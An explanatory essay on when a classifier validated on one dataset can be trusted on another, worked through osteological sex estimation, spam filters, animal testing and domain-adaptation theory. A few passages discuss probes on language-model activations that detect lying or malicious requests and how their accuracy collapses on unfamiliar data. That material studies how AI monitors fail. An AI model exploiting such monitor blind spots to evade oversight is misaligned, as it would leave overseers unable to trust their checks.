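# When a classifier tested on one set of data can be trusted on different data

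## Classifiers, reference sets and the two ways a result can shift

A classifier is a rule that turns measurements of a case into a score, and the score into a category. People build classifiers using cases whose category they know, then apply them to cases whose category they don't. Anthropologists use them to sex ancient skeletons, palaeontologists to sort the marks on fossil bones, and AI researchers to judge whether a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) is lying in an answer, based on the model's internal workings. A classifier can sort the known cases almost perfectly and still misclassify many of the new ones.

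Suppose three-quarters of the skeletons in an ancient burial ground appear to be female. If they are, archaeologists have learned something about the community, perhaps that its men died far away or were customarily buried in another cemetery. But the method of sexing may have failed on these skeletons, in which case there is no surplus of women to explain.

### The parts of a classifier

Suppose the classifier sexes skeletons by one measurement, the diameter of the head of the thigh bone, which is the ball that sits in the hip socket. This diameter is larger in men on average, and the score is its value in millimetres. Classifiers that use many measurements combine them into one score, which is used in the same way. The cut-off is the score at which the category changes. Here, a score below 45 mm means the skeleton is classified as female, and a score above it means male. These two categories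 form a closed set, meaning the classifier must assign one of them even if neither is right, so it would classify a goat's thigh bone as female.

The cut-off is a choice, and moving it to 46 mm would place more women correctly but more men wrongly. In a simulation in *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide to such choices, the cut-off that scored best on one common measure of success also produced the most serious errors. The guide therefore recommends reporting how a cut-off was chosen and on which data.

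Anthropologists get the 45 mm from a reference set, a collection of skeletons whose sex they know, often from burial or hospital records. The known sex is the label, meaning the true category of a case or what researchers take to be the true category. Some labels rest on indirect evidence. In *Towards a new osteometric method for sexing ancient cremated human remains* (2019), Cavazzuti, Bresadola and colleagues had no records for Italian cremations up to three thousand years old, so they inferred sex from grave goods, taking weapons and razors as signs of men and spindle whorls as signs of women. The skeletons in the burial ground are the target data, which usually have no labels.

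Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier gets right. It depends on the base rate, the share of cases in a population that belong to a category. In a soldiers' cemetery that is 95% male, someone who called every skeleton male without looking would be 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy removes this effect by averaging the success rates on the two sexes. For the person who didn't look, those rates are 100% and 0%, which average to 50%, the same as guessing.

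Both kinds of accuracy still depend on the cut-off. Separation, which is how far apart the scores of the two sexes lie, is the same wherever the cut-off is set. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the proportion of all man-woman pairs in the collection in which the man has the larger bone. The AUROC is 0.5 if the diameters carry no information about sex and 1 if every man's bone is larger than every woman's. It depends only on how the diameters rank, and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) points out that rank-based measures stay the same under any change to the scores that keeps them in order.

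### What a random held-out split can detect

A sufficiently flexible rule could memorise the bones it was built on, so testing it on those same bones proves little. The standard remedy is to hold out a random part of the data for testing, because a rule that had only memorised the other bones would do badly on it. Cavazzuti and colleagues picked about 70% of their individuals at random, calculated a cut-off from them, used it to sex the other 30%, and repeated the procedure a thousand times.

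But the 30% come from the same cemeteries as the 70%, and the same observers measured them with the same calipers. If people somewhere else had smaller bones, reshuffling would never reveal it. The test detects memorisation but provides very little evidence about transfer, which is success on out-of-distribution cases, those that come from a different population or process from the reference set.

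Researchers can measure how much difference this makes by holding out a whole group of cases instead of scattered single ones. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to recognise a smartphone's position in two underground mines from small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the data at random overstated performance by 0.14 compared with testing on new phones, and by 0.41 compared with testing on new people. Part of the gap comes from leakage, because the recordings consisted of overlapping windows of the same walks and a random split put near-copies of the test cases into the training data. The team kept the random split only as an upper bound.

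Another cause is a confound, a feature that goes with the category in the reference set but may not do so elsewhere. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 datasets of malicious and harmless requests and trained a probe to tell the two apart. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a language model's activations (the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text). The probe's AUROC was 0.997 on held-out cases from the same datasets, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin left out one whole dataset at a time and tested on that. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could do well just by recognizing which dataset a text came from. These one-sided datasets don't fully explain the drop, however, since Fomin also found a sizeable gap on the mixed ones.

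Equations for estimating sex from bones can perform poorly on a new sample, even one from the population they were derived from. *Evaluation of standards for sex estimation*, a study of thigh bones in Black South Africans, tested equations that earlier researchers had derived from the same population and found accuracies of only 50% to 75% on independent samples.

### A false finding from a good classifier

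The numbers in this example are invented. In the reference set, the heads of women's thigh bones average 42 mm in diameter and men's average 48 mm. The standard deviation is 2.4 mm in each sex, so about two-thirds of people are within 2.4 mm of the average for their sex. The cut-off of 45 mm is 3 mm, or 1.25 standard deviations, from both averages. If the diameters follow a bell curve, 89% of each sex falls on the correct side of the cut-off, and the AUROC is 0.96.

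Now an archaeologist applies the same cut-off to a cemetery that holds equal numbers of men and women, from a population whose thigh-bone heads were 3 mm smaller in both sexes. The women average 39 mm, well below the cut-off, so 99% of them are correctly classified as female. The men average 45 mm, exactly at the cut-off, so half of them are also classified as female. In total, about 75% of the cemetery is classified as female.

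Balanced accuracy has dropped from 89% to 75%, and the archaeologist is about to publish a false surplus of women. The AUROC is still 0.96, because the two averages are still 6 mm apart, the spread is the same, and taking 3 mm off every bone does not change how the bones rank. A cut-off of 42 mm would bring the accuracy back to 89%, but the archaeologist has no labels for this cemetery and so no obvious reason to move the cut-off.

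Something similar can happen with real bones. In one of the modern series that Cavazzuti and colleagues used for comparison, the averages were 39.9 mm for women and 45.9 mm for men. In the ancient cremations they studied, the averages were 36.6 mm and 42.1 mm, and the modern cut-off classified six of the ten ancient men as women.

### Real difference and measurement shift

A joint distribution records how often each combination of category and reading occurs. For the thigh bones it splits into two factors:

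P(sex and diameter) = P(sex) × P(diameter given sex)

The first factor is the base rate. The second is the distribution of diameters within each sex. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) writes the distribution in this order whenever the category causes the reading, as a disease causes its symptoms.

A real difference between the reference set and the target data is a difference in the property itself. Here it is a change in P(sex), because the cemetery holds a larger share of women than the reference set. A measurement shift is a change in P(diameter given sex), so the same property produces different readings and equal cases get unequal scores. Both have several names in the literature. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "prior probability shift" when only P(sex) changes and "concept shift" when only P(diameter given sex) changes.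 According to *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020), moving all the readings in one direction is enough to cause concept shift, and the missing 3 mm are an example.

*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "measurement shift" for a change in the measuring system, such as a hospital using a different scanner or a laboratory using a different tissue stain. The thigh bones don't quite fit this meaning, since the calipers haven't changed and the people really were smaller. But the archaeologist wanted to determine sex, and a given diameter is no longer the same evidence of sex. In an evenly mixed reference set, a 42 mm bone has a 96% probability of being a woman's. In the smaller population, also evenly mixed, it is equally likely to be a man's or a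 woman's. Cremation is closer to the literal meaning, since fire can shrink a bone by as much as a quarter.

A real difference in the sex ratio does not change the bones of each sex or the AUROC, but it does change how far anyone should trust a single classification. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) stresses this point for rare categories. Suppose 5% of the people in the soldiers' cemetery were women, and each sex had bones like those in the reference set. The 45 mm rule would still classify 89% of each sex correctly. Yet it would classify about 15% of the skeletons as female, and fewer than a third of those would be women, because the 11% of men it misclassified would outnumber the women.

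### Why the totals cannot decide

An apparent 75% could therefore come from different kinds of cemetery. The middle column below describes one where women were in the majority and everybody had bones of the usual size, and the right-hand column describes the evenly mixed one with smaller bones. All the figures are invented.

| | Reference set | More women, same bones | Even mix, smaller bones |
|---|---|---|---|
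| Average diameter, women / men | 42 / 48 mm | 42 / 48 mm | 39 / 45 mm |
| True share of women | 50% | 81% | 50% |
| Share that comes out female | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89% | 89% | 75% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The count is wrong even in the middle column, where the measurement has not changed, because errors in the two directions cancel out only when the sexes are equally common. Corrections exist, but they rely on assumptions of their own.

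The full list of diameters gives more information than the count. The average bone would measure about 43 mm in the mostly female cemetery and 42 mm in the evenly mixed one, and someone sure of the 6 mm gap and the bell curves could use that difference. Without such assumptions, the list doesn't settle the matter either, as covariate shift shows. Under covariate shift, the mix of readings changes but P(category given reading) stays constant. Amos Storkey gives smoking as an example in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A ban on smoking in public changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer at a given level of smoking.

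Covariate shift is a natural assumption when the reading causes the category, but an odd one for skeletons, because a small thigh bone doesn't make someone female. An archaeologist who assumed it anyway for the evenly mixed cemetery with the smaller bones would give each diameter the probability of being a woman's that it has in the reference set, average these probabilities, and estimate that 74% of the dead were women. A colleague who assumed that everyone's diameter was 3 mm smaller would estimate 50% from the same data. Both accounts fit every measurement in the cemetery. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, states the general problem that without labels for the target data, no one can distinguish two joint distributions that imply the same readings.

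Both factors can also change together. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered this situation impossible to solve. It occurred at Escoural Cave, a Neolithic burial site in Portugal. A cut-off from modern teeth classifies 26 of 35 people there as female (74%), whereas *Unbalanced sex-ratio in the Neolithic individuals from the Escoural Cave* (Granja, Araújo and colleagues, 2023) reports 23 (66%), based on protein fragments in the enamel that differ between the sexes. The surplus of women was real, but the modern cut-off exaggerated it. Tooth diameters could not have shown this without the labels that the proteins supplied for the target data. Storkey considered it negligent to put a model to use without checking it in the setting where it would be used, and noted that even a few labels from that setting carry a great deal of information.

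## What has to be assumed when the new data have no labels

Often nobody can get labels for the target data. Anyone who uses a classifier on them has to assume that it works about as well as it did on the reference set, or that its performance has changed in some known way. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what could justify such an assumption, mostly using animal experiments as their example.

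### The extrapolator's circle

Toxicologists test chemicals on rats because testing them on people would be wrong. Rats correspond to the reference set, where the answer can be observed, and humans correspond to the target. In *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, LaFollette and Shanks (1995) argued that this inference requires the two species to have no differences that bear on the effect in question, even if they are similar in many other ways. Rats, pigs and humans can all dispose of phenol, for example, but in different ways. Humans process about 80% of it by attaching sulphate and 12% by attaching glucuronic acid, while rats process 45% and 40% in these ways, and pigs rely almost entirely on glucuronic acid. LaFollette and Shanks concluded that researchers can rule out a relevant difference only after the human tests that the animals were meant to replace.

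Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, called this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi 2019) presents it in symbols. Suppose X causes Y in rats through an intermediate step Z. To check that humans work the same way, researchers would have to learn that X leads to Z in humans and that Z leads to Y. But then they would already know that X causes Y in humans, and the rat study would be unnecessary. Similarly, the direct way to check a classifier on the target data is to compare its output with the true categories, but someone who had all of those would not need the classifier.

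Steel replied that researchers can work out the mechanism in the animal and then compare only the stages of the chain where the two species are likely to differ. Late stages are the most useful to compare, because an early difference matters only if it leads to a difference later in the chain.

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from mould on food, which causes liver cancer in rats but not, as far as researchers had found, in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer too, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, describes the comparison that followed. The first stage of metabolism was similar in all three species. In the second stage, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rats, the poison also bound to DNA and produced a characteristic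 mutation that also appeared in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that the rat was a better guide to humans than the mouse.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, objected that each of these comparisons needed a study of humans or human cells, which in their view makes the rat redundant. They also doubted that researchers can know they have found the right stages. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden death, because the extra beats seemed to be the step that led to it. But the drugs set off a mechanism that nobody had suspected. In a trial with 1,827 patients who had had heart attacks, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest within ten months, compared with 1.2% of those on a placebo.

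The charge of redundancy seems too strong, because the rat studies were needed to connect mutations in cultured human cells to tumours in people. But that connection holds only if the step from mutation to tumour works the same way in both species, which Steel's method has to assume. The heart drugs are the more serious problem, because they show how a comparison can look complete when it isn't. Steel's method reduces the assumptions needed but does not remove them all.

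Khosrowi adds that the aflatoxin case was favourable because researchers had already observed both the exposure and the cancer in humans. Where nobody has ever handed out mosquito nets, no survey can show whether people who get them will hang them over their beds or go fishing with them. Khosrowi suggests asking the people concerned and testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes, although people may not do what they say they will.

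### A bound on the error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave the problem a mathematical form. One of their examples is a spam filter that engineers build on the email of existing users and then apply to a new user, who has not yet marked any message as spam. They proved that

target error ≤ reference error + ½d + λ

The reference error is the filter's error rate on the old users' mail. The distance d measures how much the two collections of mail differ, but only in ways that matter to the kind of filter in use. Take any two filters of that kind, and find how often they disagree on the old mail and how often on the new. The largest gap between those two rates, over all possible pairs, is ½d. The last term, λ, belongs to the single filter that does best on both collections together, and it is the sum of that filter's two error rates.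 (The full theorem has one more term, for the error in estimating d from samples, which shrinks as the samples grow.)

The proof compares the filter, h, with the best joint filter, h\*. Whenever h gets a new message wrong, either h\* gets it wrong too or the two disagree. So the target error of h is at most the target error of h\* plus their rate of disagreement on the new mail. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the old mail. They can disagree on an old message only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the old mail is at most the sum of their reference errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its reference error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of the reference and target errors of h\*.

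If the filter gets 2% of the old mail wrong and ½d is 5%, its error on the new user's mail is at most 7% plus λ.

The engineers can get both of the known figures from data they have. To estimate the distance, they can mark every old message "old" and every new one "new", and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If even the best classifier of a suitable kind does no better than guessing, the distance is small. Finding the best one usually takes too much computation, so engineers use an approximation.

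They cannot estimate λ in this way, because it includes the error rate of h\* on the new mail. Measuring that rate requires the true categories, which unlabelled mail doesn't provide, however much of it there is. Ben-David and colleagues therefore assume that λ is small, which for spam means that users broadly agree about what spam is. That may well be true, but λ can be large without anyone noticing. In the example of the cemetery whose people had smaller thigh bones, λ is about 30%, because no single cut-off suits both populations.

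### Two worlds with the same data

No method can do without this assumption, even if it studies the unlabelled data before classifying any of it. Suppose two people open email accounts and receive the same thousand marketing newsletters. One signed up for all of them and wants every message. The other signed up for none, so every message is spam. The unlabelled data are identical, so any filter that works from them makes the same decisions for both accounts. Each decision is right for one person and wrong for the other, so the two error rates add up to 100%, and the filter is wrong at least half the time on at least one of the accounts.

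Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this can happen even when the reference and target data look almost the same. In their example, the data are points on a line. The reference cases sit at the odd multiples of a tiny step and are all negative. The target cases sit at the even multiples, and are all negative in one scenario and all positive in the other. The two sets of points interleave so finely that the distance d is close to zero. Covariate shift, the assumption that each reading keeps its meaning, holds in both scenarios because no reading occurs in both sets. Only λ differs, from zero in the first scenario to almost 1 in the second, and a learner without target labels cannot distinguish the two.

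Expecting neighbouring readings to share a category is an assumption about the target, though usually a good one. The theorem concerns which assumptions guarantee transfer in the worst case, and it does not show that transfer usually fails. Ben-David and colleagues say that transfer plainly works in practice, for animals and people as well as machines. A small distance and a small λ together are enough to guarantee transfer, but covariate shift with only one of the two is not.

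Covariate shift is still the usual justification for reweighting, a method that gives more weight to the reference cases that most resemble the target data and then rebuilds the classifier. Reweighting is sound if the reference set has plenty of cases of every kind found in the target and each reading keeps its meaning. But it can also do great damage, as another pair of examples in the impossibility paper shows. Here are those examples with round numbers filled in.

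Readings in the reference set are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Cases below 0.7 are positive, those between 0.7 and 0.9 are negative, and those above 0.9 are positive again. The classifier must call everything below a single cut-off positive and everything above it negative. The best cut-off is 0.7, which gets 10% of the reference cases wrong. The target readings all lie above 0.9. If the target cases are positive, as in the reference set, the original classifier gets every one wrong, while a classifier reweighted to use only the reference cases above 0.9 gets every one right. If the relation between readings and labels has changed and the target cases are negative, these results are reversed. Someone with only the unlabelled readings cannot know whether reweighting will help or harm.

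### When only the base rate has changed

A stronger assumption allows an exact correction. Suppose that spam looks the same in the new account as in the old ones, that legitimate mail does too, and that only the proportions differ. Then two figures from the reference set carry over. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the classifier correctly calls positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly calls negative. The messages that the filter flags are the spam it catches plus the legitimate mail it wrongly flags:

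observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Say the filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and it flags 13.5% of a new user's mail. The true share of spam is then (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.085 / 0.85, or 10%.

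The same assumption also lets us correct the probability that a single message is spam. If half the reference mail was spam, and 80% of the messages with a certain score were spam, the odds at that score were 4 to 1. For a user whose mail is 10% spam, the odds must be multiplied by 1/9, which makes them 4 to 9. A message with the same score is then only 31% likely to be spam.

Now suppose the next user is a pharmacist, whose ordinary mail is full of drug names. The filter still catches 90% of the spam, but the engineers don't know that its specificity on this mail is 80%. Of 10,000 messages, 1,000 are spam, and the filter flags 900 of them. It also flags 1,800 of the 9,000 legitimate messages. In total it flags 27% of the mail, from which the formula estimates that 26% is spam, when the true share is 10%. With so many messages, the usual 95% confidence interval runs only from about 25% to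 27%. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so collecting more mail would narrow it around the wrong answer.

The formula sometimes gives an impossible result. If the filter flagged just 3% of someone's mail, the estimated share of spam would be negative, and in a large sample that could only mean that the sensitivity or specificity had changed. But the pharmacist's 26% looks ordinary. In the cemetery with smaller bones, the correction would increase the error, moving the apparent share of women from 75% to 81% when the true share was 50%.

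When the classifier is poor, the denominator shrinks, so a small change in the observed rate also changes the corrected estimate a lot. In a case LaFollette and Shanks discuss, defenders of animal testing had pointed out that every chemical known to cause cancer in humans also does so in rats at high doses, which would be a sensitivity of 100%. But in one study, rats developed cancer from 19 out of 20 chemicals that were probably harmless to humans, a specificity of 5%. The denominator is then 0.05. If 96% of a new batch of chemicals caused cancer in rats, the formula would put the true share of human carcinogens at 20%, and if 97% did, at 40%.

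Even the perfect sensitivity might not hold for new chemicals. LaFollette and Shanks imagine a case in which most known human carcinogens belong to one chemical family. The record would then show that rats and humans react alike to that family, but a new chemical might belong to another. The positive cases in the reference set and in the target would be different mixtures of chemicals, and a sensitivity measured on one mixture need not hold for the other.

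### Accuracy on the line

For a while, experience with image classifiers suggested that performance on new data might be predictable. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on data like their training data against their accuracy on data from elsewhere. The points often fell almost exactly on a straight line. One test compared accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with accuracy on a second collection that other researchers had built in the same way. Across 1,060 models, the line had an R² of 0.997, which means it accounted for 99.7% of the variation. For satellite images from later years than the training images, the R² was 0.984. Models built with old and new methods fell on the same line, as did models trained on only a small part of the data.

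Accuracy usually dropped on the new data, but by an amount that could be predicted from accuracy on the old data. When classifiers' new accuracies are plotted against their old ones, the points follow a straight line only if each accuracy is first converted into the number of standard deviations that would give it on a bell curve. Miller and colleagues offered a simple theory of why the line is straight. If the difference between the categories shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, the noise stays the same, and any other change points in a random direction, then a linear classifier's converted accuracy is also multiplied by about 0.7. An accuracy of 95% would become about 88%, and 99% about 95%.

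Researchers still need labels to draw the line, because they have to measure the accuracy of at least some models on the new data. But they can then use one labelled sample of that data to predict the performance of many other models.

The pattern also has exceptions, some of which Miller and colleagues found themselves. The most troubling involved models that looked for tumours in slides of breast tissue. Models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. This was a measurement shift, since the hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. The line held under another such shift, when the team added artificial fog to the CIFAR-10 photographs (R² 0.990). It broke down when they added random noise of equal strength in every direction (0.44), and largely returned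 when the noise varied in the same way as the photographs (0.93). Their theory accounts for the difference between the two kinds of noise, but they had no general way to predict which shifts would produce a line.

Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, concluded from this work and from similar tests on question answering that accuracy figures did not carry over reliably to new data, but the ranking of the models often did. A ranking helps someone choose between classifiers, but it is much less useful to someone who has a single classifier and a surprising result and needs to know how often that classifier is wrong.

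Later work has given more reasons for caution. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) looked for the line in tables of data and warned of spurious predictions when models train on uncurated text embeddings, which are strings of numbers that a language model produces from text. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests to language models. All the probes were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. Those figures come from several datasets, so they don't directly test whether the models fall on one line. But they show that 98% accuracy on familiar data is a poor guide to accuracy on new data when the kind of shift is unknown.

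The newest studies test whether more accurate models are better at detecting inputs unlike their training data, which they could then decline to classify. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers and found that detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard model, and then got very slightly worse. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) examined methods for training on data with many wrong labels. With half the labels corrupted, several methods reached nearly the same accuracy, but the resulting models differed widely in how well they could tell unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

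## Sexing ancient skeletons from the pelvis and the skull

For decades, archaeologists could not check whether they had sexed an ancient skeleton correctly. They used rules that anthropologists had worked out on modern people, and assumed that the rules also held for people with different diets and work. Geneticists then learned to determine sex from ancient DNA, which provides the missing labels for the target data. The rules for the pelvis have mostly agreed with the DNA results, but those for the skull have been much less accurate.

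### Scoring traits and measuring bones

The most informative bone is the pubis, at the front of the pelvis. It has three features known as the Phenice traits, after the anthropologist who described them. Women usually have a raised ridge across the front of the bone (the ventral arc), a lower edge that curves inwards, and a sharp crest on the strip of bone below, where men have a broad, flat surface. Further back, the greater sciatic notch is usually wide in women and narrow in men. Anthropologists also look at five features of the skull that tend to be heavier in men: the brow between the eyes, the rim of the eye socket, the chin, the mastoid process (a lump of bone behind the ear) and the nuchal crest (a ridge at the back where neck muscles attach).

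The anthropologist scores most traits from 1 (probably female) to 5 (probably male), with 3 for intermediate, and then makes an overall judgement. If the pelvis and skull indicate different sexes, the anthropologist usually relies on the pelvis.

When the pelvis is missing or broken, measurements of other bones offer an alternative. A discriminant function multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a cut-off. Bašić, Kružić and colleagues (2017), in *Sex estimation standards for medieval and contemporary Croats*, derived this one from medieval thigh bones:

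score = 0.011 × length + 0.282 × head diameter + 0.052 × shaft circumference − 22.782

All measurements are in millimetres, and the cut-off is −0.074. A thigh bone 440 mm long, with a 46 mm head and a shaft 88 mm around, scores −0.39 and counts as female. With a 48 mm head it would score 0.17 and count as male.

The function correctly sexed 53 of 57 medieval Croats and 30 of 32 modern ones. The modern result is uncertain evidence of good transfer, because sex and site were confounded. The modern men all came from a site of Second World War victims, and all but one of the modern women came from a monastery graveyard in Rijeka. Any difference in build between the people buried at the two sites could have raised or lowered the result.

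Many methods for sexing skeletons rely heavily on the same American collections of twentieth-century skeletons, above all the Terry and Hamann-Todd collections, and anthropologists often tested the methods on those collections or similar ones. *Evaluating macroscopic sex estimation methods using genetically sexed archaeological material* (Inskip, Scheib and colleagues, 2018) lists nine tests on skeletons of known sex. Sex estimates from the skull were correct in 71% to 97% of cases, and estimates from the pelvis in 83% to 97%. Like tests on a random held-out split, such tests provide little evidence of how accurate the methods are on skeletons from a medieval cemetery.

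### Sex from fragments of DNA

Ancient DNA survives as short fragments. A laboratory reads these and matches each one to a chromosome. Women normally have two X chromosomes and men have an X and a Y, so a woman's sample should contain about twice as many X fragments as a man's for the same amount of other DNA, and almost no Y fragments. Anastasiadou, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of chromosomal aneuploidy in ancient genomes*, divide the X and Y counts by the count for a baseline of other chromosomes. The X ratio is about 0.056 in women and 0.028 in men. The Y ratio is close to 0 in women and about 0.0026 in men.

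Diet, work and age don't affect these DNA ratios, so errors in sexing from DNA and from bones should have different causes. This makes the DNA result valuable as a label, although it is still an estimate.

Sex estimates from DNA can be wrong when there are too few DNA fragments. Buonasera, Eerkens and colleagues (2020), in *A comparison of proteomic, genomic, and osteological methods of archaeological sex estimation*, estimated the sex of 55 people from two ancestral Ohlone villages in California, using bones, DNA and the same kind of enamel proteins that settled the sex ratio at Escoural Cave. In samples with more than 100,000 human DNA fragments, DNA never contradicted the other methods. In samples with fewer, nine of 20 tentative DNA results contradicted the proteins, about as many as random guessing would produce.

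Rohrlach, Tuke and colleagues (2026), in *ChASM*, warn that contamination can mix male and female DNA so that a sample looks like one person with two X chromosomes and a Y. Some people did have XXY chromosomes, and a classifier that can only choose "XX" or "XY" cannot label them correctly. Anastasiadou and colleagues found three people with XXY in British burials, as well as a man with an extra Y and a person most of whose cells had a single X.

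Failing to detect a Y chromosome is also ambiguous. Some laboratories test for the amelogenin gene, which differs slightly between the X and Y chromosomes. If the DNA has decayed, a man's sample may yield only the X version and so look like a woman's.

### Two tests in England

Inskip, Bonucci and colleagues (August 2026, DOI 10.1002/ajpa.70328) compared the bones and DNA of people from two English sites, the town of Barton-upon-Humber and St James's Gardens, a burial ground in London. Most of the people had died after 1500. The team took DNA from the hardened dental plaque of 146 of them, to avoid damaging the skeletons, and left out six because their DNA had an extra Y chromosome, was contaminated or gave an uncertain result.

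For the remaining 140, the overall judgement from the bones agreed with the DNA in 137 cases, or 97.9%. The pelvis alone reached 97.8% and the skull alone 79.0%. (The article's own breakdown gives 131 correct pelves out of 135, which is 97.0%, but the difference hardly matters.)

The accuracy of single pelvic traits ranged from 70.6% for the composite arch, a curve near the sciatic notch, to 97.5% for the ventral arc. In the skull, accuracy was 82.6% for the brow and 58.9% to 68.8% for the other traits.

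DNA from dental plaque is a risky source of sex labels. In *The efficacy of whole human genome capture*, researchers initially recovered fewer than 300 fragments of the sex chromosomes from each plaque sample, a tenth of the recommended minimum. Inskip and colleagues also advise caution with the samples that gave them the least DNA. Still, wrong labels must have been rare, because if a tenth of the DNA results had been wrong for reasons unrelated to hip shape, they could not have agreed with the pelvis much more than 90% of the time.

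The earlier study by Inskip and colleagues covered 66 people from a hospital cemetery in medieval Cambridge. Sex estimated from the pelvis matched the DNA in 91.8% of cases, and sex estimated from the skull matched in 76.7%. The pelvis may have done slightly worse than in the later study because some of the Cambridge skeletons were only a quarter complete, whereas the later study selected highly complete ones. When at least two Phenice traits had survived, the sex estimated from the pelvis was correct for every man and woman.

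### What to do with the undecided

All these percentages count an intermediate skeleton as an error. Inskip and colleagues call this figure "raw accuracy" and also report accuracy among only the skeletons that received a sex. Both leave out bones too damaged to score. The choice makes little difference to the pelvis but a great deal to the skull:

| | Pelvis, undecided count as errors | Pelvis, undecided left out | Skull, undecided count as errors | Skull, undecided left out |
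|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barton and London | 97.8% | 99.2% | 79.0% | 93.2% |
| Cambridge | 91.8% | 95.7% | 76.7% | 88.4% |

An anthropologist could reach a very high accuracy on the skeletons given a sex by leaving every difficult one undecided. Raw accuracy reveals this because it counts undecided skeletons as errors, but it doesn't separate doubt from mistakes. In 2026, Inskip and colleagues concluded that a skull had about a one-in-five chance of ending up in the wrong sex category. By their own counts, 8 of the 138 skulls (6%) were assigned the wrong sex and another 21 (15%) stayed undecided.

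Much of the doubt concerns scores in the middle of the scale. The observer in that study scored 39 of the skeletons twice. For traits scored both times, the two scores were identical in 69% of cases but switched from one sex to the other in fewer than 2%.

Leaving out the undecided skulls can also distort the sex ratio, because one sex may be left undecided more often than the other. Of the 21 undecided skulls from Barton and London, 17 were men's. Among the skulls that were assigned a sex, 56% were classed as female, although only 47% of the people with a scorable skull were women. In Cambridge the error was in the opposite direction, with 31% of the sexed skulls classed as female when the true share was 37%.

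### Why the pelvis travels better

Childbirth constrains the shape of the female pelvis in every population, but no comparable function maintains the differences between men's and women's skulls. Inskip and colleagues therefore expect diet, health and physical work to affect the skull more than the pelvis. Skull shape also varies enough between populations that anthropologists use it to estimate ancestry.

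The pelvis also has a statistical advantage. In the 2026 sample, 87% of women scored 1 for the left ventral arc and 92% of men scored 5, with a single person in the middle. If a population's pelves were all slightly more masculine than those in the reference set, few women would cross the wide gap between the two groups. The nuchal crest has no such gap, because men's scores were spread over the whole scale.

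The accuracy of a skull trait can differ greatly between collections, even within one country. The nuchal crest gave the right sex for 86% of women but only 49% of men at Barton and London, and for 38% of women and 79% of men in Cambridge. Inskip and colleagues suggest that the medieval Cambridge women had done heavier manual work and developed stronger skulls. That is plausible, but different observers scored the two collections, and one may have given higher scores for the same ridge. Either explanation would be a measurement shift, and having one observer rescore both collections could distinguish them.

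Researchers who know the sex of some of their skeletons can adjust a cut-off to their own population. At Barton and London, counting a brow score of 3 as male would raise the accuracy of that trait from 83% to 90%. But in Cambridge, the same rule would have classified 8 of 21 women as men, because they scored 3 or higher.

The worst result for the skull comes from Lübeck, in northern Germany. Gupta and colleagues compared sex estimates from skulls with DNA for 43 medieval people there and found only 53.5% agreement, according to Inskip and colleagues, who do not report how many of the failures were undecided. If many were, the method did better than chance on the skulls it classified. With 43 people, sampling error alone allows a true figure anywhere from about 39% to 68%, which is still below both English results.

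The pelvis has limits too, because its shape varies with body size and perhaps with activity. Sexing by the sciatic notch was only 78% to 80% accurate at Barton and London. It is mainly the pubis that stays reliable across populations, and it often breaks. Accuracy also depends on age, because most of the differences between the sexes develop at puberty. On Slovenian skeletons from the seventeenth to nineteenth centuries, Leskovar, Mlinšek and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Morphological Sex Assessment and Genetic Sex Determination*, found that sexing by shape was 97% accurate for adults but 72% for younger people.

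### Formulas with the cut-off in the wrong place

Measurements remove some of the observer's judgement, but the cut-off between male and female depends on the body size of the population used to set it. Luna (2024), in *Test of the minimum supero-inferior femoral neck diameter as a sex predictor*, tested formulas from several countries on 295 modern Portuguese skeletons of known sex. The formulas all use the thickness of the femoral neck, the narrow part of the thigh bone just below its head. One from Nice in France correctly classified 154 of 157 women (98%) but only 44 of 138 men (32%). It would classify 84% of the collection as female, when the true share is 53%.

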